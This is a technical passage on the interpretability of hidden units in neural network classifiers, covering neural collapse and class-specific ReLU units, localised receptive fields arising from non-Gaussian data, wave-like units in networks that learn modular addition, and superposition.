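The theorem also determines the outgoing weights. A unit that is active for class k has a weight of c(1 − 1/K) to that class and −c/K to every other class, where K is the number of classes and c is a positive number that varies by unit. With ten classes, these weights are 0.9c and −0.1c. The unit therefore raises the odds of class k relative to every other class by the same factor and leaves the odds among the other classes unchanged.

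These properties are a version of neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. They found that when a deep classifier is trained long after it stops making mistakes, the activations in its last hidden layer become nearly identical for all inputs of a class, the class averages move as far apart as possible, and the outgoing weights line up with those averages. Most theoretical work on neural collapse treats the activations as numbers that training can set freely. Min, Zhu and Vidal instead derived the activations from actual inputs. In their result, only the direction of the activations collapses, because a single hidden layer cannot generally give all inputs of a class activations of the same strength.

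### Why each unit serves one class

The consequence for single units follows from the second line of the theorem. Written out over the units j, it is

Σ_j φ̄_kj φ̄_lj = 0

No term in this sum is negative, so every term must be zero. A unit with a positive entry for class k therefore has an entry of zero for every other class. Each class's average activation is a positive multiple of its φ̄_k, so the unit's average activation for the other classes is also zero. Since a ReLU's activation is never negative, an average of zero means the unit outputs zero for every training input of those classes.

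A network with four units and three classes might end up with these patterns:

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Units 1 and 2 both serve class A, and a wide network may have hundreds of units for each class. Every live unit is a local code on the training inputs, and every class has at least one, so the network also satisfies Page's definition of a localist model. It is distributed only in van Gelder's "extended" sense, in that several units can serve the same class.

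The argument depends on the ReLU, whose activations can be zero but never negative. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but both units are active in each, so neural collapse does not imply specialised units in a layer whose activations can be negative. The result also cannot hold exactly for sigmoid units, because their activations are always above zero and so no two patterns can be at right angles.

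The result also covers only the training inputs. In the two-dimensional example, a new input at (−1, 3) would activate both relu(x1 + x2) and relu(−x1).

### How restrictive are the conditions?

Orthogonal separability becomes harder to satisfy as the number of classes, K, grows, because K directions cannot all point strongly away from each other. If the cosine between any two inputs of different classes is at most −μ_d, then μ_d cannot exceed 1/(K − 1), which is about 0.11 for ten classes.

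With more than two classes, the proof of how units choose a class also requires that

X_max² / (X_min² μ_d μ_s²) < 2K − 3

where X_max and X_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest inputs and μ_s is the smallest cosine between two inputs of the same class. For ten classes the right-hand side is 17. Even if all inputs had the same length and μ_d were as large as possible, every two inputs of the same class would need a cosine above 0.73. Handwritten digits vary far too much for that. Min, Zhu and Vidal believe that this condition is a limitation of their proof and that training doesn't need it.

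Their assumption about the initial weights seems more important. Every unit must initially lean towards one class, in both its incoming and outgoing weights. With ten classes, the outgoing weights must have a cosine of at least 0.94 with the ideal pattern for some class, and fewer than one in 10,000 random sets of weights would meet this requirement. The multi-class theorem therefore mostly shows that units that already lean towards a class will specialise in it, whereas the two-class theorem shows that units with random weights sort themselves into classes. The paper suggests meeting the assumption by copying each unit's initial weights from a randomly chosen training input and its label.

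### Tests on handwritten digits

Min, Zhu and Vidal tested their predictions on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2. After they subtracted the average image, most but not all pairs of images had the sign of correlation that their theorem requires. They gave the network 50 hidden units and ordinary random initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.001, and trained it for 50 passes through the data. Three principal components then reproduced the hidden activations with an error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the images themselves. So the hidden layer had reduced the images to combinations of about three patterns, as the theorem predicts for three classes, even though neither the data nor the initial weights met its conditions.

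This is good evidence for the collapse but weaker evidence about single units, because three components would fit just as well if every unit took part in all three patterns. Min, Zhu and Vidal also plotted the units' weights, grouping the units by the class their outgoing weights favoured. Each group's average incoming weights matched the average image of the corresponding digit, but an average can hide units that also respond to another digit.

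The earlier experiment by Min, Mallada and Vidal tracked each unit's direction while a network trained on the digits 0 and 1. After about 2,000 steps, all 50 units were well aligned with one of the two digits. The alignment then dropped as the error began to fall. The researchers conjecture that units for one digit also had to fit some images of the other, because the digits are not perfectly separable in the required sense. If so, units trained on real images are most class-specific before the network classifies well.

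Min, Zhu and Vidal also attached a shallow ReLU classifier with 1,000 hidden units to a deep image network, and trained the two together on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When they rescaled the classifier's inputs to a standard size, the activations for each class collapsed towards a single direction much more clearly.

### Other data, other units

The early phase also occurs with other data and other kinds of unit, but it doesn't always lead to units for whole classes. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, studied the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small positive number α instead of replacing them with zero. Their data were linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every input x in one class, −x was in the other. Starting from small weights, every unit came to point along a single line, in the direction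 w* that best separates the classes or in the opposite direction. The outputs of an opposite pair of units combine to

s(w*·x) − s(−w*·x) = (1 + α) w*·x

so the bends in the two functions cancel and the whole network becomes a linear classifier.

An identity explains why symmetric data favour this outcome. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (2024) points out that a ReLU or leaky ReLU is the sum of a linear function and a multiple of the absolute value. The absolute value is the same for x and −x, so in a network without biases only the linear part can help give them different labels.

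The units in this network are still local codes by the cut-off definition, since w*·x is positive for one class and negative for the other. But every unit has a nonzero activation for both classes, so it contributes to the output for both. With α = 0.5, for example, an input x for which w*·x = 2 produces activations of 2 and −1 in an opposite pair of units, and −x produces −1 and 2.

Lyu and colleagues also showed that such results can be fragile. Adding three suitably chosen inputs to any linearly separable data set can make the network converge to a linear boundary that does not have the largest possible margin.

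Without special structure in the data, a ReLU unit may specialise in part of a class. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *When Will Gradient Methods Converge to Max-margin Classifier under ReLU Models?*, analysed a single ReLU unit trained on linearly separable data. Depending on the data and its initial weights, the unit could approach the maximum-margin direction of the whole positive class or of only some of its members, output zero for every input, or keep oscillating.

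Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Random Feature Amplification* that units specialise in parts of classes when each class consists of two opposite clusters. Their data are a noisy version of exclusive-or with many input dimensions and some wrong training labels. One class has clusters centred at μ1 and −μ1, and the other at μ2 and −μ2, where μ1 and μ2 are at right angles. No linear classifier does better than chance on these data. The data are also far from orthogonally separable, because inputs from a class's two clusters point in opposite directions.

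With d input dimensions, the cosine between a random unit and a cluster centre is typically about 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 dimensions. This is enough for the unit to be active for slightly more than half of one cluster and slightly less than half of the opposite one. A single large training step amplifies this small bias until the unit is active for the whole of one cluster and silent for the opposite one. Further steps strengthen the unit and keep it nearly at right angles to the other class. In the end nearly every unit is tied to one of the four clusters, and the network behaves approximately like

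relu(μ1·x) + relu(−μ1·x) − relu(μ2·x) − relu(−μ2·x)

The trained network assigns every training input its true class, including the mislabelled ones. The proof assumes that the outgoing weights are fixed and that training stops early, before the network can memorise the wrong labels.

Each unit in this network has a clear meaning, but it responds to only half of its class, so it is not a local code for the class. Together with the results on orthogonally separable data, this suggests that units come to represent groups of similar inputs, and that they represent a class only when the class forms one such group. Martin's experiments also suggest this, since his most selective units were tuned to the classes whose members were most alike.

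### The theorem and the experiments

The 2025 theorem is compatible with the scarcity of local codes in the one-hot networks of Gale and colleagues, because the two results concern different networks. But the theorem shows that one-hot outputs do not always make local codes in the hidden layer unnecessary. At least four differences could explain the contrast.

| | 2025 theorem | 2018 experiments |
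|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | mostly sigmoid |
| Loss | softmax with cross-entropy | a separate target for each output, no softmax |
| Initial weights | extremely small, already leaning towards a class | not chosen to meet these conditions |
| Data | orthogonally separable | random bits with a shared block for each class |

Gale and colleagues found that the activation function made little difference, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The evidence about the loss is indirect. Martin's classifiers for digits and clothes had a softmax but hardly any local codes, so a softmax is not enough to produce them.

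The 2018 data do not satisfy the theorem's condition because the inputs consist of zeros and ones, so no inner product is negative. Subtracting the average input does not solve the problem. Nearly all pairs from the same class would then be positively correlated, as required, but so would about 34% of pairs from different classes, according to a calculation based on how the data were generated. In the sparser version of the data, that figure falls to about 12%. Gale and colleagues found many more local codes with the sparser data, as one would expect if the theorem holds approximately for data that nearly meet its condition. However, they made that comparison in their standard networks, not in the ones with one-hot outputs.

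The scale of the initial weights seems to be the main untested difference. Phuong and Lampert consider it crucial, because units that start with tiny weights can easily change direction. With large initial weights, a wide network can fit its training data while each unit stays close to its random starting direction, so fitting the data doesn't require units to specialise. One could test the effect of scale by training ReLU networks with a softmax and one-hot targets on the 2018 data, varying the scale of the initial weights, and counting the local codes in each network.

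## When does a unit respond to only a small part of the input?

The theorems on orthogonally separable data predict which class a unit will respond to, but not how its weights will be spread over the image. The maximum-margin direction is a weighted sum of whole training images, so a unit that points along it usually has non-zero weights all over the image. Under other conditions, training produces units with localised receptive fields, meaning that their weights are close to zero outside one small region.

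### Why localisation is surprising

Engineers often build localisation into a network. In a convolutional network, each hidden unit receives input from only a small window of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights. In a fully connected network, every unit has a weight for every pixel, and its structure doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours. The network would learn to classify the images equally well if we shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, with its weights shuffled to match.

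Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, use a stronger version of this symmetry. If plain gradient descent starts from Gaussian random weights, rotating the whole input space does not change how well a fully connected network learns, even though each new "pixel" is then a mixture of many old ones. They describe a task that a convolutional network can learn from a fixed number of examples, while a fully connected network needs a number that grows with the square of the input dimension. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, found that a convolutional network needs more examples if its window is larger than the task requires.

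In a fully connected network, then, only the training data can cause localisation. The rotation symmetry implies that correlations between neighbouring pixels are not enough. Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of various widths and angles. Suppose the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position, and the images are Gaussian, so that averages and pairwise correlations determine their distribution. Sliding each wave by its own random distance then leaves that distribution unchanged. This sliding is a rotation of the input space, so training is just as likely to produce a given set of weights as the same weights with their waves slid apart.

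A localised receptive field is a sum of many waves that line up in one place and cancel everywhere else. If each wave is shifted independently, the weights nearly always spread across the whole image, so localised fields should be very rare with Gaussian data. Sharp edges also require many waves to line up, which is why Gaussian images look blurred.

### Measuring localisation

The usual measure is the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a unit's incoming weights:

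IPR = Σ_i w_i⁴ / (Σ_i w_i²)²

If only one pixel has a nonzero weight, the IPR is 1. If 100 pixels have the same nonzero weight a and the rest have zero weight, the IPR is 100a⁴/(100a²)² = 0.01. In general, if n weights are equal and the rest are zero, the IPR is 1/n. Multiplying all the weights by a nonzero constant doesn't change the IPR.

| Weights | IPR |
|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 |
| Four pixels, equal weights | 0.25 |
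| 100 pixels, equal weights | 0.01 |
| 784 pixels, random Gaussian weights | about 0.004 |
| 784 pixels, weights forming a single wave | about 0.002 |

The IPR measures how few pixels have large weights, but not whether those pixels are close together. Four equal nonzero weights give an IPR of 0.25 whether they form a small square or lie in the four corners of the image, so one also has to look at an image of the weights.

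### An experiment with sharp and blurred images

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, showed that a fully connected network with one hidden layer can develop localised receptive fields without any special pressure to do so. They made artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. For each image they drew a blurred Gaussian pattern z and transformed every pixel separately:

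x = erf(g z/√2) / Z(g)

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and Z(g) keeps the variance of each pixel at 1. When the gain, g, is close to zero, the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range and the image stays Gaussian. A gain of 1 spreads the pixel values evenly between two limits. With a gain of 3, about 58% of pixels are within a tenth of the limits, so the image consists mostly of bright and dark patches with sharp edges between them.

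The network had to distinguish two classes of images that differed in the typical size of their patches. Before the transformation, the correlation between two pixels three places apart in a row was 0.32 in one class and 0.75 in the other. Every pattern is as likely as its negative, so no pixel is brighter on average in one class than in the other. The network therefore has to use the relations between pixels.

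With 100 hidden units, the network classified more than 98% of images correctly. About half of the units had localised receptive fields and detected the class with larger patches. The other half detected the class with smaller patches, and their weights formed rapidly oscillating waves across the whole image. In related experiments, the localised fields together covered the whole input and closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

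As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images whose covariances, and therefore pairwise correlations, matched those of the transformed images. Accuracy was slightly lower, and the units again divided into two groups, but none had a localised field. All the weights formed waves, and the IPR stayed close to zero throughout training. This is strong evidence that localisation depends on something other than pairwise correlations, as the symmetry argument predicts.

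The timing of learning also supports this. In a smaller network with eight hidden units, the test error at first followed the same course for both kinds of image. The errors diverged when the weights began to localise, so the network seems to have learned the pairwise correlations first and the sharper structure later.

In the main experiment, all the outgoing weights were fixed at 1/100, unlike in an ordinary classifier. When Ingrosso and Goldt trained the outgoing weights as well, localised fields appeared early but later gained an oscillating part. With ReLU units and cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, some units developed localised fields and others developed fast or slow waves.

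### How a single unit becomes localised

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how this happens in a single ReLU unit without a bias. The unit learns to output 1 for the class with long-range correlations and 0 for the other. For images with many pixels, its weights early in training approximately follow

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ_1 w / √(w·Σ_1 w)) − (Σ_0 + Σ_1) w

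Here τ is the learning rate, and Σ_1 and Σ_0 are the covariance matrices of the long-range and short-range classes. The function φ, called the amplifier, applies to each entry of the list separately. If every pixel has a variance of 1, entry i is the correlation between pixel i and the unit's weighted sum within the long-range class. The first term therefore increases the weights of pixels that are already positively correlated with that sum. The second term limits the overall size of the weights.

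The amplifier depends on how the values of a single pixel, X, are distributed:

φ(a) = average of X erf(X a / √(2(1 − a²)))

For Gaussian pixels this is exactly a straight line, φ(a) = 0.80a. For pixels that are always −1 or 1, it curves upwards:

| Correlation of the pixel with the unit | φ, Gaussian pixels | φ, pixels of −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| 0.4 | 0.319 | 0.337 |
| 0.8 | 0.638 | 0.818 |

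If one pixel is four times as correlated with a unit as another, training pushes its weight four times as hard when the pixels are Gaussian, and about five times as hard when they take only two values. In the two-valued case, if the random initial weights are slightly larger in one region, the pixels there are more correlated with the unit, so their weights grow disproportionately, which increases the correlation further. Neighbouring pixels are correlated with each other, so their weights grow too, and the region eventually dominates the rest of the image.

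The property that matters most is the excess kurtosis of the pixel values. To calculate it, one averages the fourth power of a value's distance from the mean, divides by the square of the variance and subtracts 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and −2, the lowest possible value, for pixels that are −1 or 1 with equal probability. It is positive when most values are near the mean and a few are extreme. For pixels with a variance of 1 and a small correlation a,

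φ(a) ≈ 0.80 (a − excess kurtosis × a³/6)

so negative excess kurtosis makes the amplifier curve upwards and positive excess kurtosis makes it flatten out. In the images of Ingrosso and Goldt, the excess kurtosis is close to 0 when the gain is very small, −1.2 at a gain of 1 and about −1.8 at a gain of 3.

Lufkin and colleagues therefore predict localisation if the excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, and none if it is sufficiently positive. The approximation can't be used to predict the outcome near zero, because the amplifier can flatten at first and curve upwards later. They also assume that distant pixels are nearly independent and that shifting an image or reversing its sign doesn't change its probability.

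They also proved that inputs with an elliptical distribution prevent localisation, whatever their kurtosis. In such a distribution, points of equal probability form ellipses (or their equivalents in more dimensions). This broad family includes Gaussian distributions, but also others with many extreme values. Unless the two covariance matrices happen to be related in an unusual way, the unit's weights settle into a single wave. Three simulations, including one with infinite kurtosis, gave waves or nearly constant weights. The symmetry argument explains this, because sliding the waves leaves any elliptical distribution with these correlations unchanged.

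### How well the prediction holds

The prediction is very accurate for a single unit. Lufkin and colleagues trained a single unit from 30 starting points on each of many data sets. The IPR was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to zero when it was positive. This held for two ways of generating the images. For data with pixels of −1 or 1, the equation also predicted the exact position of the largest weight in 26 of 28 runs. In the other two, the unit localised somewhere quite different.

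With ten hidden units and fixed outgoing weights, the fields were sharply localised when the data had an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and formed slow waves when it was 3.28. The pattern was less clear when the outgoing weights were also trained. At an excess kurtosis of −1.17, three of four randomly sampled units were localised, though less sharply than a single unit, and the fourth had a slow wave. At 3.28, none of the four sampled units was localised.

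Lufkin and colleagues conclude that interactions between units play no significant role in localisation. Their experiments support this conclusion on whether localised fields appear. But a theory of a single unit doesn't explain why half of the units in the 100-unit network developed waves instead, or why the localised fields of different units spread out to cover the input.

### Photographs and pruning

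Photographs also contain localised structure that pairwise correlations miss. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) compared two standard methods of finding patterns in small patches of photographs. Principal components analysis, which uses only the pairwise correlations, found waves that extended across the whole patch. Independent component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of pixel values with the least Gaussian distribution, found localised edges. In three deep convolutional networks, the weighted sums in the first layer became much less Gaussian between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and localised edge filters appeared at the same time.

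Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, found that repeatedly removing the smallest weights from a fully connected network trained on photographs gives it localised receptive fields, which ordinary training does not usually produce. They trained a network with three hidden layers on ImageNet32, which contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They deleted the 30% of weights in each hidden layer that were closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. Repeating this until only about 1% of the weights remained raised accuracy from under 9% to over 12%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

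After pruning, the remaining weights of a first-layer unit mostly connected it to pixels close to one another. Many formed short lines or patches of colour, often with positive weights beside negative ones, as in an edge detector. When Pellegrini and Biroli used much less training data, pruning no longer improved accuracy and the remaining weights were scattered.

Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, tested whether this process also depends on non-Gaussian images. They pruned a network with two hidden layers over ten rounds, leaving 2.8% of the weights. The remaining weights were localised when the network was trained on ImageNet32, but had no obvious structure when it was trained on Gaussian images with approximately the same averages and covariances. This control is less exact than the one with artificial images because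 its covariances came from only about 100 photographs per class, which is few for half a million pairs of pixels.

Removing weights at random did not produce localised fields, so having few weights left is not enough. Removing the same number of small weights all at once produced noisier fields than removing them in rounds. Redman and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which each round of removal makes the units' weighted sums less Gaussian, and the next round of training then localises the weights further. To test this, they calculated how deleting each weight would change the kurtosis of its unit's weighted sum. Through the first six rounds, deleting one of the weights that were later removed in the eighth would on average have made the sum more Gaussian. After the seventh round, it would have made the sum less Gaussian.

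This pattern fits the proposed loop, but it is a correlation. The pruning rule depends only on weight size, and nobody varied the kurtosis independently to see whether localisation followed.

Redman and colleagues also note an apparent conflict with the theory of a single unit, because the weighted sums in their network had positive excess kurtosis. However, the theory's condition is about the excess kurtosis of single pixels, which can be negative even when that of a weighted sum is positive. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and have the same value 95% of the time. Each pixel has an excess kurtosis of −2. Their difference is zero 95% of the time and −2 or 2 otherwise, so its excess kurtosis is 17. An edge detector computes differences of this kind, so positive excess kurtosis in its weighted sum does not contradict the theory. It is still unclear whether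 the theory extends to photographs, since they meet its other conditions only roughly.

### What a localised unit tells the classifier

A unit with a localised receptive field provides evidence about one region, which is rarely enough to identify a class, so reliable classification requires evidence from many regions. In a simplified version of the patch-size task, suppose two neighbouring pixels, each −1 (dark) or 1 (bright), have the same value in 60% of images with small patches and 80% of images with large ones. The unit relu(x1 + x2 − 1) is active only when both pixels are bright, which happens in 30% of the small-patch images and 40% of the large-patch ones. If the classes are equally common, the odds in favour of large patches are 4 to 3 when the unit is active and 6 to 7 when it is inactive.

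The 100-unit network of Ingrosso and Goldt had to combine evidence from many units in this way, even though half of its units each responded to only a small part of the input. Its outgoing weights were all fixed at 1/100 and its activations lay between −1 and 1, so no unit could change the output by more than 0.02, while the target outputs for the two classes were 2 apart.

With more classes, a localised feature is usually relevant to several of them. Pellegrini and Biroli examined the photographs that most strongly activated some of their first-layer units. These units responded to local details, such as edges and patches of colour, that were not directly related to the 1,000 classes. Like the edge-tuned cells in Roy's argument about the brain, such a unit is local for a feature but not for a class. It can contribute to the logits of several classes, and the network needs other units to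 distinguish between them.

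## What do units represent when no unit stands for a class?

A network can classify every input correctly even if no single hidden unit stands for a class. Sometimes each unit still has a short, exact description, but the network identifies the class only by adding up the contributions of many units. In other networks, single units respond to several unrelated features. The best-understood examples of units with exact descriptions come from networks that do modular arithmetic.

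### Addition as a classification task

On a clock, 10 plus 5 is 3, because counting starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In the classification task based on addition modulo p, a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must output c, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Each of the p possible remainders is a class, and there are p² possible inputs. The network has 2p input units, one for each value of a and one for each value of b, and exactly two are on at a time.

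When p is 5, for example, class 2 contains the pairs 0+2, 1+1, 2+0, 3+4 and 4+3. No two of these pairs share an input unit, but pairs from different classes sometimes do, such as 1+1 and 1+2. Members of a class are therefore less alike than members of different classes. Orthogonally separable data, which lead to one class per unit, have the opposite property.

The task became popular because of "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training pairs and only much later, often suddenly, starts to give the right answer for pairs it was not trained on.

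### How waves add up to an answer

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found a formula for weights that solve the task when the hidden units square their weighted sums. Only one input unit is on for each number, so a hidden unit's weighted sum is just its weight for a plus its weight for b. In Gromov's solution, both sets of weights form waves:

cos(wa + f) + cos(wb + g), with w = 2πk/p

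The whole number k is the unit's frequency, the number of cycles that each wave completes over p steps. The phases f and g shift the two waves sideways.

Write A for wa + f and B for wb + g. Squaring the sum gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

The last term, cos(w(a + b) + f + g), depends on a and b only through their sum. Because w is a multiple of 2π/p, changing that sum by p leaves the term unchanged, so it wraps around as the clock does.

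The unit's outgoing weight to class c is cos(wc + f + g). Multiplying the useful term by this weight gives

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 2f + 2g)

The first part no longer contains the phases, and it is largest when c equals a + b modulo p. Every other term in the unit's contribution contains f, g or both. For instance, the product of cos(A − B) and the outgoing weight includes ½cos(w(a − b − c) − 2g). If many units have the same frequency but different phases, these terms are positive for some units and negative for others, so they cancel in the sum.

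A single frequency doesn't separate the classes well when p is large. With p = 97 and k = 1, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1 for the right class and 0.998 for the classes next to it. But the cosines for all frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 add up to (p − 1)/2, or 48 when p = 97, for the right class and −½ for every other class.

With p = 5 there are only two frequencies, and w is 72 or 144 degrees. Let f and g each take the values 0, 120 and 240 degrees in every combination, which makes nine units per frequency. The unwanted terms then cancel exactly. Here are some of the contributions when a = 3 and b = 4, so that the right answer is 2:

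| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with w = 72°, f = 0°, g = 0° | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Unit with w = 72°, f = 120°, g = 0° | −0.75 | −1.46 | −0.16 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Unit with w = 72°, f = 120°, g = 120° | −1.25 | 1.68 | 2.29 | −0.26 | −2.45 |
| All nine units with w = 72° | −3.64 | 1.39 | 4.50 | 1.39 | −3.64 |
| All nine units with w = 144° | 1.39 | −3.64 | 4.50 | −3.64 | 1.39 |
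| All 18 units | −2.25 | −2.25 | 9.00 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

The three single units favour classes 0, 3 and 2. Since a squared number is never negative, each unit favours the same class for every input, and only the strength of its contributions changes. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares such contributions to biased votes, which give a reliable result only when there are many of them.

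The unit with both phases at 120 degrees has its highest average activation for class 2, but it is a poor detector of that class. Its activation is 0.37 for 0+2 and 2+0, 2.50 for 3+4 and 4+3, and 3.83 for 1+1. For pairs outside the class it ranges from 0.004 to 3.34, so no cut-off comes close to separating class 2 from the rest. The unit's average activation over all the pairs in a class is exactly 1 plus its outgoing weight to that class, so this average runs from 0.02 for class 4 to 1.91 for class 2. A selectivity measure based on averages would therefore link the unit to class 2 despite the overlap.

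### Do trained networks find this solution?

Gromov's formula uses random phases, so the unwanted terms cancel only approximately, and the cancellation improves as the layer gets wider. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured the formula's accuracy at different widths when p is 97. With 64 squaring units the formula gives the right answer for 95.6% of pairs, and with 128 for 99.97%. ReLU units need a wider layer and reach 97.9% with 256. A layer of 64 units can't contain a separate unit for each of 97 classes, so high accuracy here doesn't depend on having one.

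Gromov also trained networks by ordinary gradient descent and found nearly the same solution. The weights formed waves, and the phase of each unit's outgoing wave was close to the sum of its two incoming phases. The trained phases cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases did.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring units (384 for p = 97) whose weights give the largest possible margin over all p² inputs. In any such network, each unit has a single frequency, its outgoing phase is the sum of its incoming phases, and every frequency occurs in at least one unit. Maximising the margin here produces units that contribute to nearly all the classes, but on orthogonally separable data it is associated with units that each serve one class, so the difference must come from the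 data.

The theorem describes the best solution and doesn't show that training reaches it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) follows the training itself, on a generalised version of the task. Each unit's weights start as a mixture of frequencies, and all but one of these frequencies fade as the phases align. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses describe the weights in terms of waves from the start. It tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training pairs, in networks trained with some wrong labels. There is little dispute about the end result. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) describes the sum of cosines that peaks at c = a + b as the known explanation of how these networks work.

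The solution depends on the structure of the task. Gromov's formula extends to any sum of a function of a and a function of b, such as a² + b², because a² can replace a in the incoming weights. Gromov had no such formula for multiplication, though networks can learn the task. For a³ + ab² + b, networks failed on new pairs even after training on more than 90% of all pairs.

### A ReLU network before and after it generalises

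Swaroop examined a more ordinary classifier, with 256 ReLU hidden units and cross-entropy loss. It learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the 9,409 possible input pairs, and Swaroop repeated the training from 15 random starting points.

The incoming weights of most units formed square waves instead of smooth ones. Each weight was near a fixed positive or a fixed negative value, except where the sign changed. If every weight is exactly 1 or −1, a unit's weighted sum is 2, 0 or −2. The ReLU then outputs 2 when both numbers fall in the positive halves of their cycles and 0 otherwise, so the unit computes "and", like h2 in the exclusive-or network.

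Such a unit is active for about a quarter of all pairs. Even in the class with its highest outgoing weight, it is active for only about half of the pairs, and the share falls steadily to almost zero in the classes with the lowest weights. Swaroop calculated that the unit adds 0.20 to the correct logit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the noise is more than three times the signal. Summed over 256 units with independent phases, the signal is about 52 and the noise about 11.

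To identify the units with wave-like weights, Swaroop divided the strength of each unit's strongest frequency by the average strength of all its frequencies. Random weights score between 2 and 3. Most units scored above 7.5, and nearly all the rest scored below 5. In three of the runs, an average of 233 of the 256 units were in the high group. Each unit in this group had the same frequency in all three of its sets of weights, and its outgoing phase matched the sum of its incoming phases almost perfectly (correlation 0.9986). Silencing the units in the low group changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points.

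Swaroop then asked whether these patterns exist before a network generalises. The tests used networks that had just reached 99% accuracy on their training pairs, and others that never generalised well because up to 30% of their training labels were wrong. For each network, Swaroop found the strongest frequency and the phases of every unit, replaced the incoming weights with perfect square waves and the outgoing weights with perfect cosines, and tested the modified network on unseen pairs.

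| Wrong labels in training | Network at the end of training | With ideal waves | Network just after memorising | With ideal waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 0.04% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% | 0.10% | 67.6% |

Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1% accuracy, the same as guessing, so the procedure doesn't create the solution. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network already has. The evidence that the network already has the right frequencies and phases is strong, but the procedure also gives every unit the same strength and removes the biases, which matters early in training. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases that the networks had just after memorising, accuracy was only 37% to 63%, because the units were not yet balanced enough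 for the unwanted terms to cancel.

The phase rule also held for squaring units and for GELU and SiLU, two smooth variants of the ReLU, although their weights did not form square waves. With tanh, an S-shaped function ranging from −1 to 1, phases either followed the rule or differed from it by half a cycle.

These units are easy to misdescribe if one doesn't know that their weights follow waves. For example, when p = 97, a unit with frequency 30 and no phase shift has its five largest weights at a = 0, 13, 42, 55 and 84. Someone who saw only that list would probably think the unit responds to several unrelated numbers.

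### More features than units

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A feature here is any property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The most influential explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Van Gelder uses "superposition" more broadly, for any case where the same units represent different items.

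Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea by storing three colours in two numbers. Each colour has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network adds up the directions of the colours that are present and stores the result as a pair of numbers. To read a colour back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that colour's direction, adds the two products and applies a ReLU.

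| Colours present | Stored pair | Red, before and after ReLU | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 → 1 | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | −1 → 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The network recovers a single colour perfectly, because the interference from overlapping directions is negative and the ReLU removes it. It recovers two colours at half strength. All three colours together produce the same stored numbers as no colour, so no method of reading those numbers could tell the two cases apart. Both stored numbers are polysemantic. The first goes up for red and down for green and blue, and the second goes up for green and down for blue.

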